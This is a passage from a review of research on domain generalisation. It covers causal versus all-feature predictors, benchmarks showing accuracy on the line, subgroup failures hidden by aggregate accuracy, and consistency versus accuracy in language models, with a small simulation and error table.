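Much of the theory behind stress tests assumes that a model will be robust if it relies on the right features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, covering health, employment, education, benefits and voting. For each task, they sorted the features by their causal relationship to the outcome. In the diabetes task, education and former smoking are *causal*. Obesity is only *arguably causal*, because diabetes and its treatment also affect weight. High blood pressure is *anti-causal*, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

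They then trained 42,000 models on different sets of features. In all 16 tasks, the models with access to every feature did best in both the original and new domains, within error bars. In seven tasks, these models also lost significantly less accuracy between domains than causal models did. Methods designed to find invariant relationships didn't beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

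A diabetes model that uses only causal features does not use blood pressure or any other non-causal column, so its flip rate under edits to those columns is exactly zero. A model that uses all the features will flip on some of those edits. Ranking the two by flip rate would therefore favour the causal model, even though it did no better in any of the 16 tasks and was often clearly worse.

In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain, even though they predicted poorly on their own. Models that used only the anti-causal features did about as well as a constant guess in the original domain, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new one.

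Defenders of the causal approach have several replies, the simplest being that many of the causal models were too weak for a fair comparison. In seven tasks, these models did little more than predict the most common label, so the comparison shows only that a few weak features predict less well than many features, which is unsurprising.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) found that, in the three tasks with the largest gaps, many supposedly causal features had the least stable relationship with the outcome. When predicting income, for example, the relationship changed a lot for place of birth and race. For many non-causal features, the relationship barely changed. They conclude that the features were wrongly classed as causal or that there were unrecorded confounders, so the theory's assumptions didn't hold.

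They also show how much depends on the size of the shift. In a simplified version of their simulation, the outcome is

$$y = x + s\,r + \text{noise},$$

where x is the causal feature, r is the other feature, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. (Read literally, the equation makes r a cause as well. What matters is that its relationship with y can change.) During training s = 1. A model that learned to use both features has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)² in a new domain, and a model that uses only x has an error of 1 + s².

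| Strength of the second feature in the new domain | Error using both features | Error using x only |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| s = 0.7 | 1.09 | 1.49 |
| s = 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| s = 0 | 2 | 1 |
| s = −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The model with both features performs better until the second feature has lost half its strength. This trade-off underlies Veitch and colleagues' minimax theorem.

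Nastl and Hardt doubt that the theory's assumptions hold in practice, though they don't dispute the theory itself. They point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. Smaller classes, for example, may have improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California. In one of their tasks, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, models did better in the new domain without the feature that records which skill the question tests, even though that skill is clearly a cause.

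They also suggest why using all the features might work. They argue that if the domains are positive reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in all of them. That holds if the weights depend only on the features, as when older people become more common but the chance of diabetes for a given person stays the same. It fails if the weights also depend on the label. For example, the film-review sites in the opening section are reweightings of one another by genre and rating, and the best way to use genre reverses from one site to another.

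The replies support the theory more than they help a developer apply it. Machlanski and colleagues object that Nastl and Hardt didn't check whether features were stable before classing them as causal, but a developer with no labels from the new domain can't check that either. Nastl and Hardt relied on published research and expert advice, which is about the best most teams could do.

### When higher ordinary accuracy is a bad sign

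Taori and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under natural shifts. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also reports strong correlations for many models on photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. If this held everywhere, the best advice would be to pick the most accurate model and skip the stress test.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern reflects the benchmarks more than the world. Suppose a misleading cue raises accuracy in the original domain. If it still helps in the new one, models that use it will do better in both, and the points will fall on a rising line. Such a benchmark can't reveal the harm of relying on the cue, because no harm occurs. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation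 Learning* (2024), a benchmark is useful only if the association between the cue and the label reverses or weakens enough. In the simulation above, the association has to lose more than half its strength.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes the motivating case as a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images also show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on ordinary test data but misses patients who haven't been treated yet, the ones it is most important to find.

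Salaudeen and colleagues audited widely used benchmarks and found that most show accuracy on the line. If they are right, these benchmarks are also poorly suited to judging counterfactual stress tests. For example, a test that detects a model's reliance on chest tubes does not help predict its robustness to a shift if the tubes are equally informative in both domains.

A strong overall correlation can also hide failures. Suppose two models score 80% and 90% on ordinary data. On 70% of the new data they score 75% and 88%, and on the other 30% they score 60% and 45%. The second model scores higher on the new data overall, 75.1% to 70.5%, but much lower on nearly a third of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for subsets where higher ordinary accuracy goes with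 lower accuracy on the new data, and found some that contained more than half of the new examples.

A search of this kind can find such subsets partly by chance, since it looks for examples that weaker models happen to get right. The subsets' size and their members' shared, recognisable features make chance less likely. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) also found that ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the shift were inversely correlated on several real datasets, so the pattern isn't confined to constructed examples.

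This still risks circularity. If researchers count a benchmark as valid only when ordinary accuracy fails to predict accuracy under shift, then ordinary accuracy will fail on every valid benchmark. That rule is fine for comparing methods meant to remove misleading cues, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how often ordinary accuracy will fail under its own shifts. On the benchmarks that people happened to collect, ordinary accuracy did predict accuracy under most shifts.

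### Language models

Few studies measure both consistency under paired edits and accuracy in a new domain for the same language models. The film-review papers allow rough checks, but one uses only five models and the other only six training sets. Recent work mostly measures just one of the two, or compares consistency with accuracy on the same benchmark.

The closest study is *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), which compares the out-of-domain performance of question-answering models with specific failures that earlier research had documented in such models. It examines the reverse question, whether accuracy on new datasets reveals reliance on shortcuts, and challenges the common assumption that it does. If accuracy on a new dataset is a poor indicator of shortcut reliance, tests for shortcuts may also predict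 that accuracy poorly.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions and measured how often each model kept its answer. Consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 among larger models. Among smaller models it was −0.51, because some weak models gave the same wrong answer however the question was worded. Ranking models by consistency would therefore work fairly well for larger models but would tend to put the less accurate smaller models first. Each data point is one model on one dataset, so easy datasets could produce some of the positive correlation by raising both scores.

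Similarly, *Found in Translation* (2025) reports that stronger models generally answered translated questions more consistently, with GPT-4o ahead of its smaller version. Both studies fit the table of six invented classifiers, where general ability accounts for everything.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* proposes a way to separate the two. It sorts pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, then compares the consistency of two methods within each group. If a question has one right answer, two right answers always agree, and a right answer never agrees with a wrong one, so nearly all differences in consistency must come from pairs where both answers are wrong. With only two possible labels, two wrong answers must also agree, which leaves no differences to measure. For a sentiment classifier, it makes more sense to compare models with equal accuracy on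 the original reviews.

The evidence about training is slightly more developed. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) trained several open models to give matching answers across languages. On a multilingual exam benchmark, this raised their consistency with English by about 5 to 18 points, depending on the model and language. Consistency and accuracy also improved on five tasks outside the training domain.
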